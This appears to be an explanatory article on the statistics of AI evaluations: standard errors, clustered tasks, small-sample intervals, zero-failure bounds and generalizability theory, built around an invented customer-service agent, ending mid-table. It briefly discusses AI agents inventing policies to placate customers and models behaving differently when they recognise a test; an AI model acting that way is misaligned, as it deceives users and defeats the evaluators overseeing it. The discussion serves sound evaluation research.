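# Measurement error and uncertainty when AI test scores are used to forecast behaviour in deployment

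## What lies between a test score and a forecast

Companies test AI systems before release and use the results to predict how the systems will perform, or misbehave, in use. Regulators and customers use the published results in the same way. Each such test is an *evaluation*, a set of tasks or questions, called *items*, that a system attempts under fixed conditions and that are scored by a rule. The score usually differs somewhat from the quantity the tester wanted to know, and this difference is the *measurement error*. A forecast based on the score includes that error and adds more, because later use never quite matches the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap" between results before deployment and behaviour in the real world. The gap affects measures of both what systems can do and how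 they tend to act.

### One test and one forecast

Suppose a company has built a customer-service agent that can look up orders, write to customers and issue refunds. The agent is a language model with a *scaffold*, the software around the model that gives it tools and instructions and turns its output into actions. Before release, the company runs the agent once on 200 tasks, made up of 40 families of five similar tasks, such as five versions of a late parcel or five versions of a double charge. A *grader*, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether each task counts as solved. The agent solves 140 tasks, or 70%, and the company predicts that it will solve about 70% of customers' requests next quarter.

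The announcement claims more than it seems to, because it takes the score from one day's test, 140 out of 200, and applies it unchanged to thousands of requests that nobody has written yet. Getting from that score to a forecast takes at least four steps, and the company mentioned none of them.

A forecast has to extend from the items on the test to similar items. Whoever wrote the late-parcel tasks could have written five others, some easier and some harder, and the error that comes from which tasks happened to be included is called *sampling error*. NIST's *New Report* (2026), the US standards agency's announcement of a statistical guide for AI evaluations, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the score on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", the score over the wider population of questions like them. A company forecasting next quarter needs generalized accuracy, which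 is the more uncertain of the two.

A forecast also has to extend the score from the test's conditions to others. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run on the same 200 tasks might give a score of 136 or 145, and rewording the instructions might move the score further. Test theorists use the word *facet* for any condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the items, the prompt, the scaffold or the grader. The error at this step is variation across facets that a single run cannot reveal.

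The company also treats the grader's verdict as a measure of real success. A program that marks a task as solved whenever a refund goes through will pass an agent that refunded the wrong order. Wrong verdicts like this are called grading error, and they are often biased in one direction.

The last step is the move from the test setting to customers, who leave out order numbers, lose their temper, switch languages halfway and occasionally try to cheat. This change of setting introduces error, which *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) divides into two parts. The mix of cases may shift, and the test environment may differ from production even for identical cases.

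Calculations based on the score can introduce two more errors. If the company fits a curve to the results and reports a value from it, the curve may have the wrong shape. If the company uses the score to predict a different outcome, such as customer satisfaction, the two will be only loosely related even if both are measured perfectly.

The steps are an old idea. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, describe the measurement theorist Michael Kane's scheme of four inferences: from a performance to a score, from the score to performance across the whole test domain, from there to real life, and from real life to a decision. In the invented case, the decision might be to let the agent answer customers without supervision, and even a perfectly accurate 70% wouldn't settle whether that is wise. Cook and Hatala advise writing the assumptions down before collecting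 evidence and testing the most doubtful ones first.

In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) argues that two well-supported inferences may not form a well-supported chain, because the second study may not start where the first ends. Suppose the company has two sound studies of "customer service". One measures how the agent does on fresh test tasks, and the other shows that staff who review the agent's drafts catch most of its mistakes. If the agent will write to customers directly, without staff review, the second study does not support the forecast. Reynolds also draws on the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle that any set of observations fits several generalisations. If every test task happened to include an order number, 140 successes would fit "handles 70% of customer requests" and "handles 70% of requests that come with an order number" equally well. Adding more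 tasks with order numbers would not distinguish between them.

### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary for these errors comes from testing people. Practitioners in psychometrics (the science of test scores), medicine and forensic psychology faced the problem first because they had to act on short tests long before anyone could see the outcome. A university admits an applicant after a three-hour exam, a doctor orders surgery after a scan, and a parole board wants to know whether a prisoner will be violent after release. Cook and Hatala remark that medical educators usually want to know how a trainee would do in real life rather than in a simulation.

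The *true score* is the average score that a system would get over all equivalent repetitions of the test. The name can mislead slightly, and Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, warn against treating the true score as a definitive measure of the ability being tested. It depends on what the tester counts as a repetition. The agent might average 72% over reruns of the same 200 tasks and 68% over new tasks of the same kinds. Both would be true scores, so the company has to say which one it means.

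*Random error* changes from one repetition to the next and averages out to zero. *Bias*, or systematic error, stays. Two lines of arithmetic keep them apart:

observed score = true score + random error

true score = quantity wanted + bias

Suppose that the agent really solves 64% of tasks of these kinds, and that a lenient grader adds 4 points every time. The true score is then 68%. On the day of the test the agent drew slightly easy tasks, which added 2 points of random error, and the company saw 70%. Running the test a hundred times and taking the average would bring the figure down to about 68% and leave it there. (Test theorists often reserve "measurement error" for the random part. Anyone who has to forecast needs both parts, 6 points in this example.)

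The *standard error of measurement*, or standard error for short, is the typical size of the random error in one observed score. For 140 successes in 200 tasks, it would be about 3 percentage points if the tasks were unrelated. But the tasks come in families, so the real figure is probably larger.

A *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions, would contain a fixed unknown quantity a stated share of the time, usually 95%. The interval for the agent's true score is roughly 64% to 76%, again on the generous assumption that the tasks are unrelated. A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain a future outcome. It is wider than the confidence interval for an average because it must allow for chance in the future outcome as well as in the test. For the share of the next 100 requests that the agent solves, it is about 59% to 81%, even assuming that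 customers' requests are exactly like the test tasks.

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in observed scores that reflects real differences between the systems tested. More loosely, it means consistency across occasions, editions of the test, and raters (Livingston, 2018, *Test Reliability*). It is meaningful only for a group of systems. Suppose the company tests ten agents and their scores have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, a variance of about 42. A standard error of 3.2 points gives an error variance of about 10, so the reliability is 1 − 10/42, or roughly 0.75. If the agents were more alike, with a standard deviation of only 4 points, the same test with the same standard error would have a reliability of about one third. A published reliability figure therefore applies to a particular test and group of test-takers, and it can be low simply because the test-takers are similar.

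*Validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for their proposed use, according to the 1999 American *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (quoted in Lane's *Validity Evidence for Assessments*, 2023). The agent's 70% may therefore be a valid basis for choosing between two versions of the product but a poor basis for promising anything to customers. When the score is used to make a forecast, the relevant kind is *predictive validity*, which is how well the score predicts a later outcome, called the *criterion*. For AI evaluations, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) identifies the criterion as performance in real-world deployment. For the agent, this is the share of requests it actually solves next quarter.

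*Calibration* is agreement between forecast rates and observed rates. If the company gives each of 1,000 requests a 70% chance of success and the agent solves about 700, the forecast was well calibrated. It may still have been of little practical use, because giving every request the same 70% doesn't help the support desk tell which 300 or so will fail.

### A repeatable test can forecast badly

If the agent gave identical answers on every run and the grader was always consistent and correct, there would be no random variation, and the score on these 200 tasks would be 140 every time. Most people would call that an excellent test.

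Suppose that one of the 40 families consists of disputed refunds, and that the agent solves only one of those five tasks. It solves 139 of the other 195, or 71.3%. Disputed refunds make up 2.5% of the test, because the test's author gave every family the same weight. Among real customers, though, they make up 30% of requests, since people with simple problems sort them out on the website. If the agent does exactly as well on each kind of request as it did in the test, the share it solves next quarter will be

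0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 71.3% ≈ 56%.

The forecast is off by 14 points, and repeating the test would not expose the mistake. 56% lies well outside the confidence interval of 64% to 76% because the interval accounts only for chance in drawing tasks from the mix that the test's author chose.

Lee and Harris note that bias can reduce validity without affecting reliability at all. If the same lenient grader adds 4 points to every agent's score, the ranking of the agents and the spread of their scores don't change. Similarly, for AI systems already in use, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that an organisation can measure something consistently and report it accurately but still have no support for the claim it wants to make.

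The blood test for prostate-specific antigen is a well-known example from medicine. Cook and Hatala describe it as highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening. Antigen levels are often high in men without cancer, which leads to unnecessary biopsies, and treating the cancers doctors find often doesn't improve the outcome. The test is still useful for monitoring patients after treatment.

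### Capability and propensity

The forecast so far has been about success. Companies and regulators also want to forecast misbehaviour, which requires a different kind of measurement. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally distinguishes a *capability*, what a system can do, from a *propensity*, what it tends to do.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". It distinguishes competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). The agent's 70% measures performance. The same model might have solved 80% with better instructions, so the score is weak evidence of what the agent cannot do. An overall percentage also doesn't show where a capability's limit lies. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability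 to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a high jumper. If we know that she clears two metres, we can predict how she will do at any new height. Her success rate of 85% across past attempts gives us almost no prediction unless we also know how high those bars were.

A propensity is how often a system does something in given circumstances, and it relates to success in a different way. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, write the difference as two formulas. For a capability they use a standard curve from test theory,

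P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the item, and a the steepness of the curve. When ability equals difficulty the chance of success is 50%, and more ability always helps. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the item, and A scales the peak. For example, an agent that is too reluctant to grant refunds turns away customers who are owed one, and an agent that is too willing pays anyone who asks. Forecasts of success therefore depend mainly on capability but also on tendencies, because an agent that knows the refund rules perfectly can still fail by being too generous.

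Forecasts of misbehaviour depend much more on propensity. Suppose the company worries that the agent will invent a returns policy to calm an angry customer. Any system that writes fluent sentences can do this, so a capability test would come back positive whether the agent did it in one conversation in ten or one in a million. The 70% score doesn't narrow that range, because the grader counted solved requests and the agent may have solved some of them by inventing a policy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that showing a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt it. The paper credits the distinction between capability and propensity to earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues.

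The rate also depends on circumstances that a capability test usually holds fixed or leaves out, such as how many customers are angry, whether the instructions pressure the agent to close requests quickly, and whether anyone checks its work. The test itself may also change what the model does if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. The test then measures only how often the model misbehaves under observation.

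A capability result can set an upper limit on what an AI system could do in deployment. An agent with no access to the refund system cannot issue wrongful refunds, whatever its tendencies. Such a limit is hard to establish by testing, because a failed attempt may only mean that the testers didn't draw the ability out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It also recommends assessing propensities alongside capabilities to judge how likely harm is. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI likewise has providers examine propensities, such as a model's tendency to make things up, as a source of risk beyond the model's capabilities.

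For the invented returns policy, the company would therefore need a second test that puts the agent in front of many angry customers, leaves it free to lie, and counts how often it lies.

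## Sampling error in a single test result

Whether the company counts solved requests or invented returns policies, it counts them on only the 200 tasks that somebody happened to write. The error this causes is the easiest kind to calculate if we assume that those tasks are a random draw from a much larger pool of similar tasks, most of them unwritten. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this pool a "super-population" and treats the average score over it as the quantity to estimate. Much of the later work on error bars for language models starts from that paper.

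### The standard error of a success rate

Give each task a score of 1 if the agent solves it and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent would solve a share p of the whole pool, a randomly drawn task scores 1 with probability p. The variance of that score is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p).

The variances of unrelated scores add up, so the total over n tasks has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get an average divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

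SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The company doesn't know p, so it uses the observed 0.70 and gets a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. According to the central limit theorem, the average of many unrelated scores roughly follows a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. That gives the interval of about 64% to 76%.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. An interval of plus or minus 2 points would take about 2,000 tasks.

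### Tasks that come in families

Some of the 200 tasks are related. If the agent misreads the parcel-tracking tool, it will probably fail all five late-parcel tasks for the same reason, and the company will learn little more from five failures than from one.

Write v for the variance of one task's score, m for the number of tasks in a family, and ρ for the correlation between two scores from the same family. The family's total score then has variance mv + m(m − 1)ρv, where the second term comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of tasks. Without any correlation it would be mv. The ratio of the two is the *design effect*, a standard quantity in survey statistics:

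design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five tasks per family and a correlation of 0.3 within families, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The standard error rises from 3.2 to 4.8 points, and the interval widens to about 61% to 79%. The company's 200 tasks provide about as much information as 91 independent tasks (200/2.2 ≈ 91).

Miller recommends a formula that needs neither equal families nor a value for ρ:

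SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)).

Here sᵢ is the score on task i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different tasks in the same family. If the model tends to succeed or fail on tasks in a family together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

The correction can be large. When Miller applied it to Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. It barely changed on RACE-H, another reading test. If all groups within a test are assumed to be the same size, the design effect formula gives within-group correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three tests. The 0.3 in the invented case is therefore plausible, but the company would have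 to check it.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found an even wider spread of correlations. GSM-Symbolic is a maths test made by putting different names and numbers into templates. For the model Qiu tested, results on two problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. For programming tasks from the same code repository in SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was typically only about 0.04. Qiu then drew many 100-problem tests from GSM-Symbolic. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across tests when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. In the ten-template tests, the ordinary interval, which treats the problems as unrelated, was about as wide as before but contained the true score only about half the time.

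So a company with money for more testing should usually write new task families before it writes more versions of existing ones. With ρ at 0.3, doubling the number of versions in each of the 40 families lowers the agent's standard error from 4.8 to 4.4 points. Doubling the number of families produces the same total of 400 tasks but lowers the standard error to 3.4 points.

Corrections calculated from the test itself also need a reasonable number of families. Qiu tried a *cluster bootstrap*, which repeatedly redraws whole templates at random from the test to see how much the score varies. With ten templates, its 95% intervals contained the right value 85% of the time. For SWE-bench tests drawn from a single repository, the intervals never contained it, because there was no other repository to draw. Qiu instead takes ρ from earlier evaluations on the same benchmark. On SWE-bench, results from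 three earlier systems were enough to predict the spread for a typical new one, although individual systems differed considerably.

### Comparing two versions of the agent

Suppose the company builds a second version, and it solves 150 of the same 200 tasks, or 75%. Is it better? If the two tests had used different tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

SE(difference) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) ≈ 4.5 points,

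which puts the improvement anywhere from −4 to +14 points. But both versions attempted the same tasks, and a hard task is likely to be hard for both. Miller recommends taking the difference task by task, so that the shared difficulty cancels. The formula becomes

SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r),

where r is the correlation between the two versions' scores across tasks. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, puts r between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular evaluations. At 0.5 the company's interval runs from −1 to +11 points, and at 0.7 it only just excludes zero. (The families widen both intervals again, unless the two versions differ by about the same amount on every kind of task. Miller gives a clustered version of the paired formula too.)

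Pairing requires only that someone keep the task-by-task results, which published leaderboards often leave out. An invented example in Miller's paper shows why it matters. A model called Dreadnought beats another, Galleon, on two of three benchmarks, so a buyer might reasonably pick Dreadnought. After pairing and clustering, the only difference distinguishable from chance is Galleon's lead on the third benchmark.

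### Repeated answers and the size of a test

Part of the variance comes from the model's own randomness. Let x be the agent's long-run success rate on a given task, and σ² the variance of its attempts at that task. If the company runs every task K times and averages the results, then, leaving the families aside,

variance of the score = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)/n.

Repeating each question reduces only the variance that comes from the model answering the same question differently on each attempt. In Miller's example, where the model's success rates on individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two attempts per question cut the score's total variance by a third compared with one attempt, and four cut it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

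Suppose that two thirds of the agent's variance lies between tasks (0.14 out of 0.21) and one third within them. Ten runs would lower the standard error from 3.2 points to 2.7, and infinitely many would lower it to 2.6. Treating the ten runs as 2,000 separate tasks would give a standard error of 1 point, which is too low because attempts at the same task are correlated, like tasks from the same family.

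A tester could also turn down the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Miller advises against this, partly because it changes the behaviour under study and partly because it can increase the variation between questions, which triples in Miller's example. At temperature zero, the model may always correctly answer a true-or-false question that it previously got right 60% of the time, and always miss one that it previously got right 40% of the time.

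Repeating questions helps much more when comparing two models than when forecasting from one system's score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated the two kinds of variance for many pairs of models and found that the randomness in answers was usually larger than the variation from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two typical models need to differ by about 11 points before an unpaired comparison with one answer per question can tell them apart. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. The pairing removes most of the variation due to question difficulty, so most of what remains is randomness, which averaging reduces. A single system's score can't be paired in this way, so the variation in difficulty remains, which is why repetition helped little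 in the agent's case.

Wang also criticises reporting only the spread between repeated runs of the same questions, as the Terminal-Bench developers did for their test of command-line tasks. That spread does not measure how the score would change with other questions.

The last of Miller's recommendations is *power analysis*, which means working out before the test how many questions it needs. To detect a true difference of δ between two models 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, the number of unrelated questions is

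n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ².

Here ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' long-run success rates. With ω² = 1/9, no randomness in the answers and a difference of 3 points, n is 969. Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. With 198 questions, close to the company's 200, and fairly random answers, the smallest reliably detectable difference is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten, so the company's 5-point improvement would usually go undetected in both cases.

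### Small tests

Few demanding evaluations have 1,000 questions, because good questions are expensive to write. Testers often split even large evaluations into categories. FrontierMath, for instance, has about 300 research-level maths problems in 23 categories, a few of which have fewer than three problems.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested whether the usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, still works for small tests. Checking an interval requires knowing the true success rate, so they simulated the evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 artificial tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then measured the interval's *coverage*, which is how often it contained the true rate. Coverage was 92.5% with 100 questions and lower with fewer. The ordinary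 bootstrap, which redraws single questions from the test, also fell short of 95%.

They recommend two replacements. The statistician Edwin Wilson published the first in 1927. The usual interval takes the standard error from the observed rate p̂, which is unreliable when n is small. Wilson's interval contains instead every true rate p for which the observed result would not be surprising, using the standard error that p itself implies. Solving for p gives

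(p̂ + z²/2n)/(1 + z²/n) ± (z/(1 + z²/n)) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²), with z = 1.96.

The other replacement is Bayesian. It starts from a *prior*, a distribution describing the tester's beliefs about the success rate before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats every success rate as equally likely, the updated distribution after k successes in n tasks is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Bowyer and colleagues found that both methods had close to the right coverage at every sample size they tested.

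The agent solved one of its five disputed-refund tasks. For that result the usual formula gives a standard error of 17.9 points and an interval that starts below zero:

| Result | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian, even prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | −15% to 55% | 4% to 62% | 4% to 64% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% to 100% | 57% to 100% | 54% to 99.6% |
| 140 of 200 | 64% to 76% | 63% to 76% | 63% to 76% |

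The second row shows the more dangerous case in practice, because a zero-width interval looks like certainty. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals also collapsed to zero width with real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question maths competition. With 200 tasks, the choice of method makes little difference.

The first row matters for the company because the corrected forecast of 56% assumed that the agent's success rate on disputed refunds was 20%. If that rate could be anywhere from 4% to 62%, the forecast could be anywhere from 51% to 69%, even if everything else were known exactly.

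How poorly the usual methods perform depends on the data. In the main comparison in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), bootstrap intervals for pass-or-fail scores had 69% coverage with 15 items and 91% with 100, while Wilson intervals stayed near 95% throughout. On real evaluation data, bootstrap coverage was higher, at 86% and 95%. Miller considers the ordinary formula adequate for tests with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree for tests with thousands, but decline to name a size at which it becomes safe. There is little reason to look for such a threshold, since Wilson's interval is no harder to calculate and does no worse on large tests.

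Tests are often both small and clustered. In the clustered simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only one method had the right coverage at every size. This Bayesian method gave each family of tasks its own success rate and estimated from the data how much those rates varied around the overall rate. A simpler fix is to use the effective number of tasks in Wilson's formula. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this approach, with a further adjustment for few clusters, had coverage of about 95%, compared with about 92% for a bootstrap that ignored the clusters. For the agent, a 70% success rate on an effective 91 tasks gives an interval of roughly 60% to 78%.

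### When nothing went wrong

Now suppose the company runs its second test, with 1,000 conversations with angry customers, and the agent doesn't invent a returns policy in any of them. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which can't be right. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be before a clean result would be surprising. If the agent invents a policy in a share q of such conversations, the chance of n clean ones in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives the upper 95% bound:

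q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 1,000 clean conversations, the bound is 0.3%. If the agent then has 10 million similar conversations, the clean test is compatible with 30,000 invented policies.

The same formula can set the size of a test in advance. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying systems trained by trial and error, calculates that about 45 failure-free episodes can show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. Rarer failures require far larger tests, so the company would need about 3 million failure-free conversations to show that the agent invents a policy less than once in a million conversations.

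Even 0.3% is too low a bound if groups of similar conversations tend to pass or fail together. If the company wrote 200 angry customers and made five versions of each, and all five versions always get the same result, the test has only 200 independent trials and the bound rises to 1.5%. The correlation between versions can't be estimated from 1,000 identical scores, so we can't tell from this test which figure is closer.

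Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers how much a clean result should change someone's mind. One example is AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. If a model refuses all of them, the odds that it complies 0.5% of the time rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14, which is good evidence for the lower rate. The odds that it complies 0.05% of the time rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, since they can be quite informative about common failures even though they provide very little evidence about rare ones.

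Unless testers extrapolate from near misses, they can lower the bound only by running more trials or better ones. Kaur illustrates the second option with invented numbers. If a skilled attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attack shifts the odds towards "safe" by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 ordinary prompts would in Kaur's rare-failure example. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models would give no evidence about whether a model is safe.

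The rule of three covers a failure that the tester defined beforehand, whereas *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method for failures that nobody thought to define. The method puts an upper bound on the chance that the next input produces a kind of failure not yet seen, and recalculates the bound as testing goes on. The bound is designed to hold at every point in the sequence, so the developer may keep checking it and stop once it is low enough. The simplest version requires the test inputs to be independent draws from one fixed distribution, which for customer service would mean a sample of real requests.

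### A fixed benchmark and the pool behind it

All these intervals are for the whole pool of tasks. Sometimes only the 200 tasks themselves matter, for example when a contract lists them as acceptance tests. The only uncertainty is then the agent's own randomness. With the variance split assumed earlier, the standard error falls to √(0.07/200), or 1.9 points, and the interval narrows to 66% to 74%. If the agent always gave the same answers, the interval would shrink to a single point, 70%, but the interval for the pool would still be at least as wide as 64% to 76%.

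NIST's statistical guide distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the test's own tasks, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on new tasks of the same kind. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of the difference in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They recorded the clicks and keystrokes of a frontier model's successful attempts at OSWorld, a test of computer use in which each task always starts from the same state. A small script then replayed them with no input from the screen. It scored 71.1%, slightly more than the model's own 70.6%. On a benchmark that varied the data, appearance and starting screen, a replay script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%. The first script's 71.1% was its actual benchmark accuracy on OSWorld, but its generalized accuracy would have been close to zero.

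The guide itself, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, proposes a *generalized linear mixed model* for the analysis. In its simplest form, such a model looks like this:

log(P/(1 − P)) = θ − b,

where P is the chance that a system answers a question correctly, θ is the system's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The model is "mixed" because it treats abilities as fixed quantities and difficulties as random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, whose width it estimates from all systems' answers together. Averaging P over the questions actually on the test would give benchmark accuracy. Averaging it over the whole bell curve, including questions that nobody has written, gives generalized accuracy.

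Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. NIST's summary shows the results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, using the mixed model only for generalized accuracy and simple averages for the rest. The choice of method hardly changed the estimates, but it did change the intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the common practice of dividing the standard deviation of the results by √n gave intervals that were too wide, because it includes uncertainty from sampling questions, although the benchmark's questions are fixed. For generalized accuracy, the same practice was valid but imprecise. Running each question several times narrowed the intervals, and the mixed model narrowed them further. Some pairs of models differed clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a buyer could be sure which model did better on the test but not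 which would do better on similar questions.

The extra precision depends on the statistical model's assumptions, such as the bell curve of question difficulties. NIST points out that the fitted model offers some ways to check these assumptions. It can also expose oddities in a benchmark. In GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty labels assigned by the question writers were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. In another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, two groups of tasks had the same average score of roughly 83% for different reasons. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On logic problems, the questions were more similar in difficulty, and the models were less consistent on each one.

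The right interval for the agent depends on what the company treats as random. D'Oro and colleagues treat the apps in their benchmark as fixed, because they chose them deliberately, and let only the scenarios within each app vary. If the company's 40 families covered everything customers ask, in the right proportions, it could treat the families as fixed too. Correlation within families would then lower the standard error to 2.7 points and narrow the interval to 65% to 75%. If the 40 families are only the ones somebody thought of, the right interval is still 61% to 79%.

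### What the intervals leave out

Employees write a company's test tasks or copy them from old support tickets, rather than drawing them at random from a pool. Easy, tidy cases tend to be over-represented because they take less work to write and grade. The formulas can't account for this, and the corrected forecast of 56% lies outside even the clustered interval.

The intervals also hold the instructions, the scaffold and the grader constant. If customers' requests change over the next quarter, the pool itself changes.

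A larger test doesn't help with any of this, and it can make a wrong forecast look better supported. In the earlier example, the agent really solves 64% of its tasks and a lenient grader adds 4 points. With 200 unrelated tasks and an observed score of 70%, the interval just includes 64%. With 20,000 tasks, the score would settle near 68%, and the interval of roughly 67% to 69% would exclude the true rate.

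## Variation across runs, prompts and scaffolds

The company's interval of 61% to 79% accounts for variation between tasks but not for changes in how the agent is run. Engineers may rewrite the agent's instructions before launch, or replace the scaffold with one that can search past conversations. Even if nobody changes anything, a second run on the same tasks would probably give a different score. Test theorists have a standard method for estimating how much each of these affects a score, starting from a simple model of the score.

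### Classical test theory

In classical test theory, the random error in an observed score is unrelated to the true score. Across a group of test-takers their variances therefore add up, and the formula for reliability is

reliability = σ²(true) / (σ²(true) + σ²(error)).

Nobody can observe a true score, so testers usually estimate reliability from the data, for example by testing the same group twice and correlating the results. Rearranging the formula gives the standard error of measurement:

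SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability),

where SD is the standard deviation of the observed scores.

Suppose the company is choosing a model for its next agent. The publisher of a customer-service benchmark reports a reliability of 0.90 for 30 models, whose scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard error is then 12 × √0.10, or 3.8 points, so two models' scores must differ by about 1.96 × √2 × 3.8 = 10.5 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. That margin is wide, even though a reliability of 0.90 is a common minimum for important decisions based on psychological tests. *We need to talk about reliability* (Matheson, 2019) points out that the standard error at that level is still almost a third of the standard deviation.

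As with the ten agents earlier, reliability is lower when the members of a group are more alike. The company's four shortlisted models have a standard deviation of only 5 points, so with the same standard error, reliability is 1 − 3.8²/5², or 0.42. Matheson compares this to a bathroom scale, which always shows that a brick is heavier than a feather but can't measure small differences between bricks from the same factory.

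Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, calls the size of the noise "absolute reliability" and its size relative to the differences within the group "relative reliability". Only relative reliability changed when the company went from 30 models to four. A forecast for a single agent depends on absolute reliability, so a published reliability coefficient is of little use for forecasting unless the publisher also gives the standard deviation.

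### Separating the sources of error

Classical test theory combines all error into a single term, so it doesn't show where the error comes from. If the company reran the same tasks with the same scaffold and got nearly the same ranking of models, it would calculate a high reliability, even if another scaffold would have reversed the ranking.

*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, gives each facet its own error term. The tester first chooses the *object of measurement*, the thing whose scores should differ, such as the model. The tester then lists the facets and decides which are fixed and which are samples from a wider range. *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory* explains that this range should cover every observation the decision maker would accept as a substitute for the one in hand. A *generalizability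 study* then estimates a variance for each facet and each combination of facets. A *decision study* uses those variances to project how reliable a different test would be, such as one with twice as many tasks or another scaffold.

What counts as error depends on what the test is meant to measure. If a model works unusually well with one scaffold, that is a real advantage for a company that has settled on that scaffold. For a company that rewrites its scaffold every few months and wants the model that is better in general, the same advantage adds error to the test score.

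The choice of scaffold can greatly change the gap between two models' scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. With a minimal scaffold, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks and DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4%. With R2E-Gym, the scaffold used to train DeepSWE-preview, they solved 34.9% and 34.4%. Each figure is an average of ten runs, so chance can't explain why Devstral-2's lead shrank from 32 percentage points to half a point.

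A *model–scaffold interaction* is an effect that depends on the pairing of model and scaffold. If a scaffold instead added 10 points to every model's score, the ranking would stay the same, but any forecast of a success rate would change.

### A projection by hand

Suppose the company runs a pilot with several models and scaffolds and estimates these variances, in squared percentage points, for one attempt at one task:

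| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
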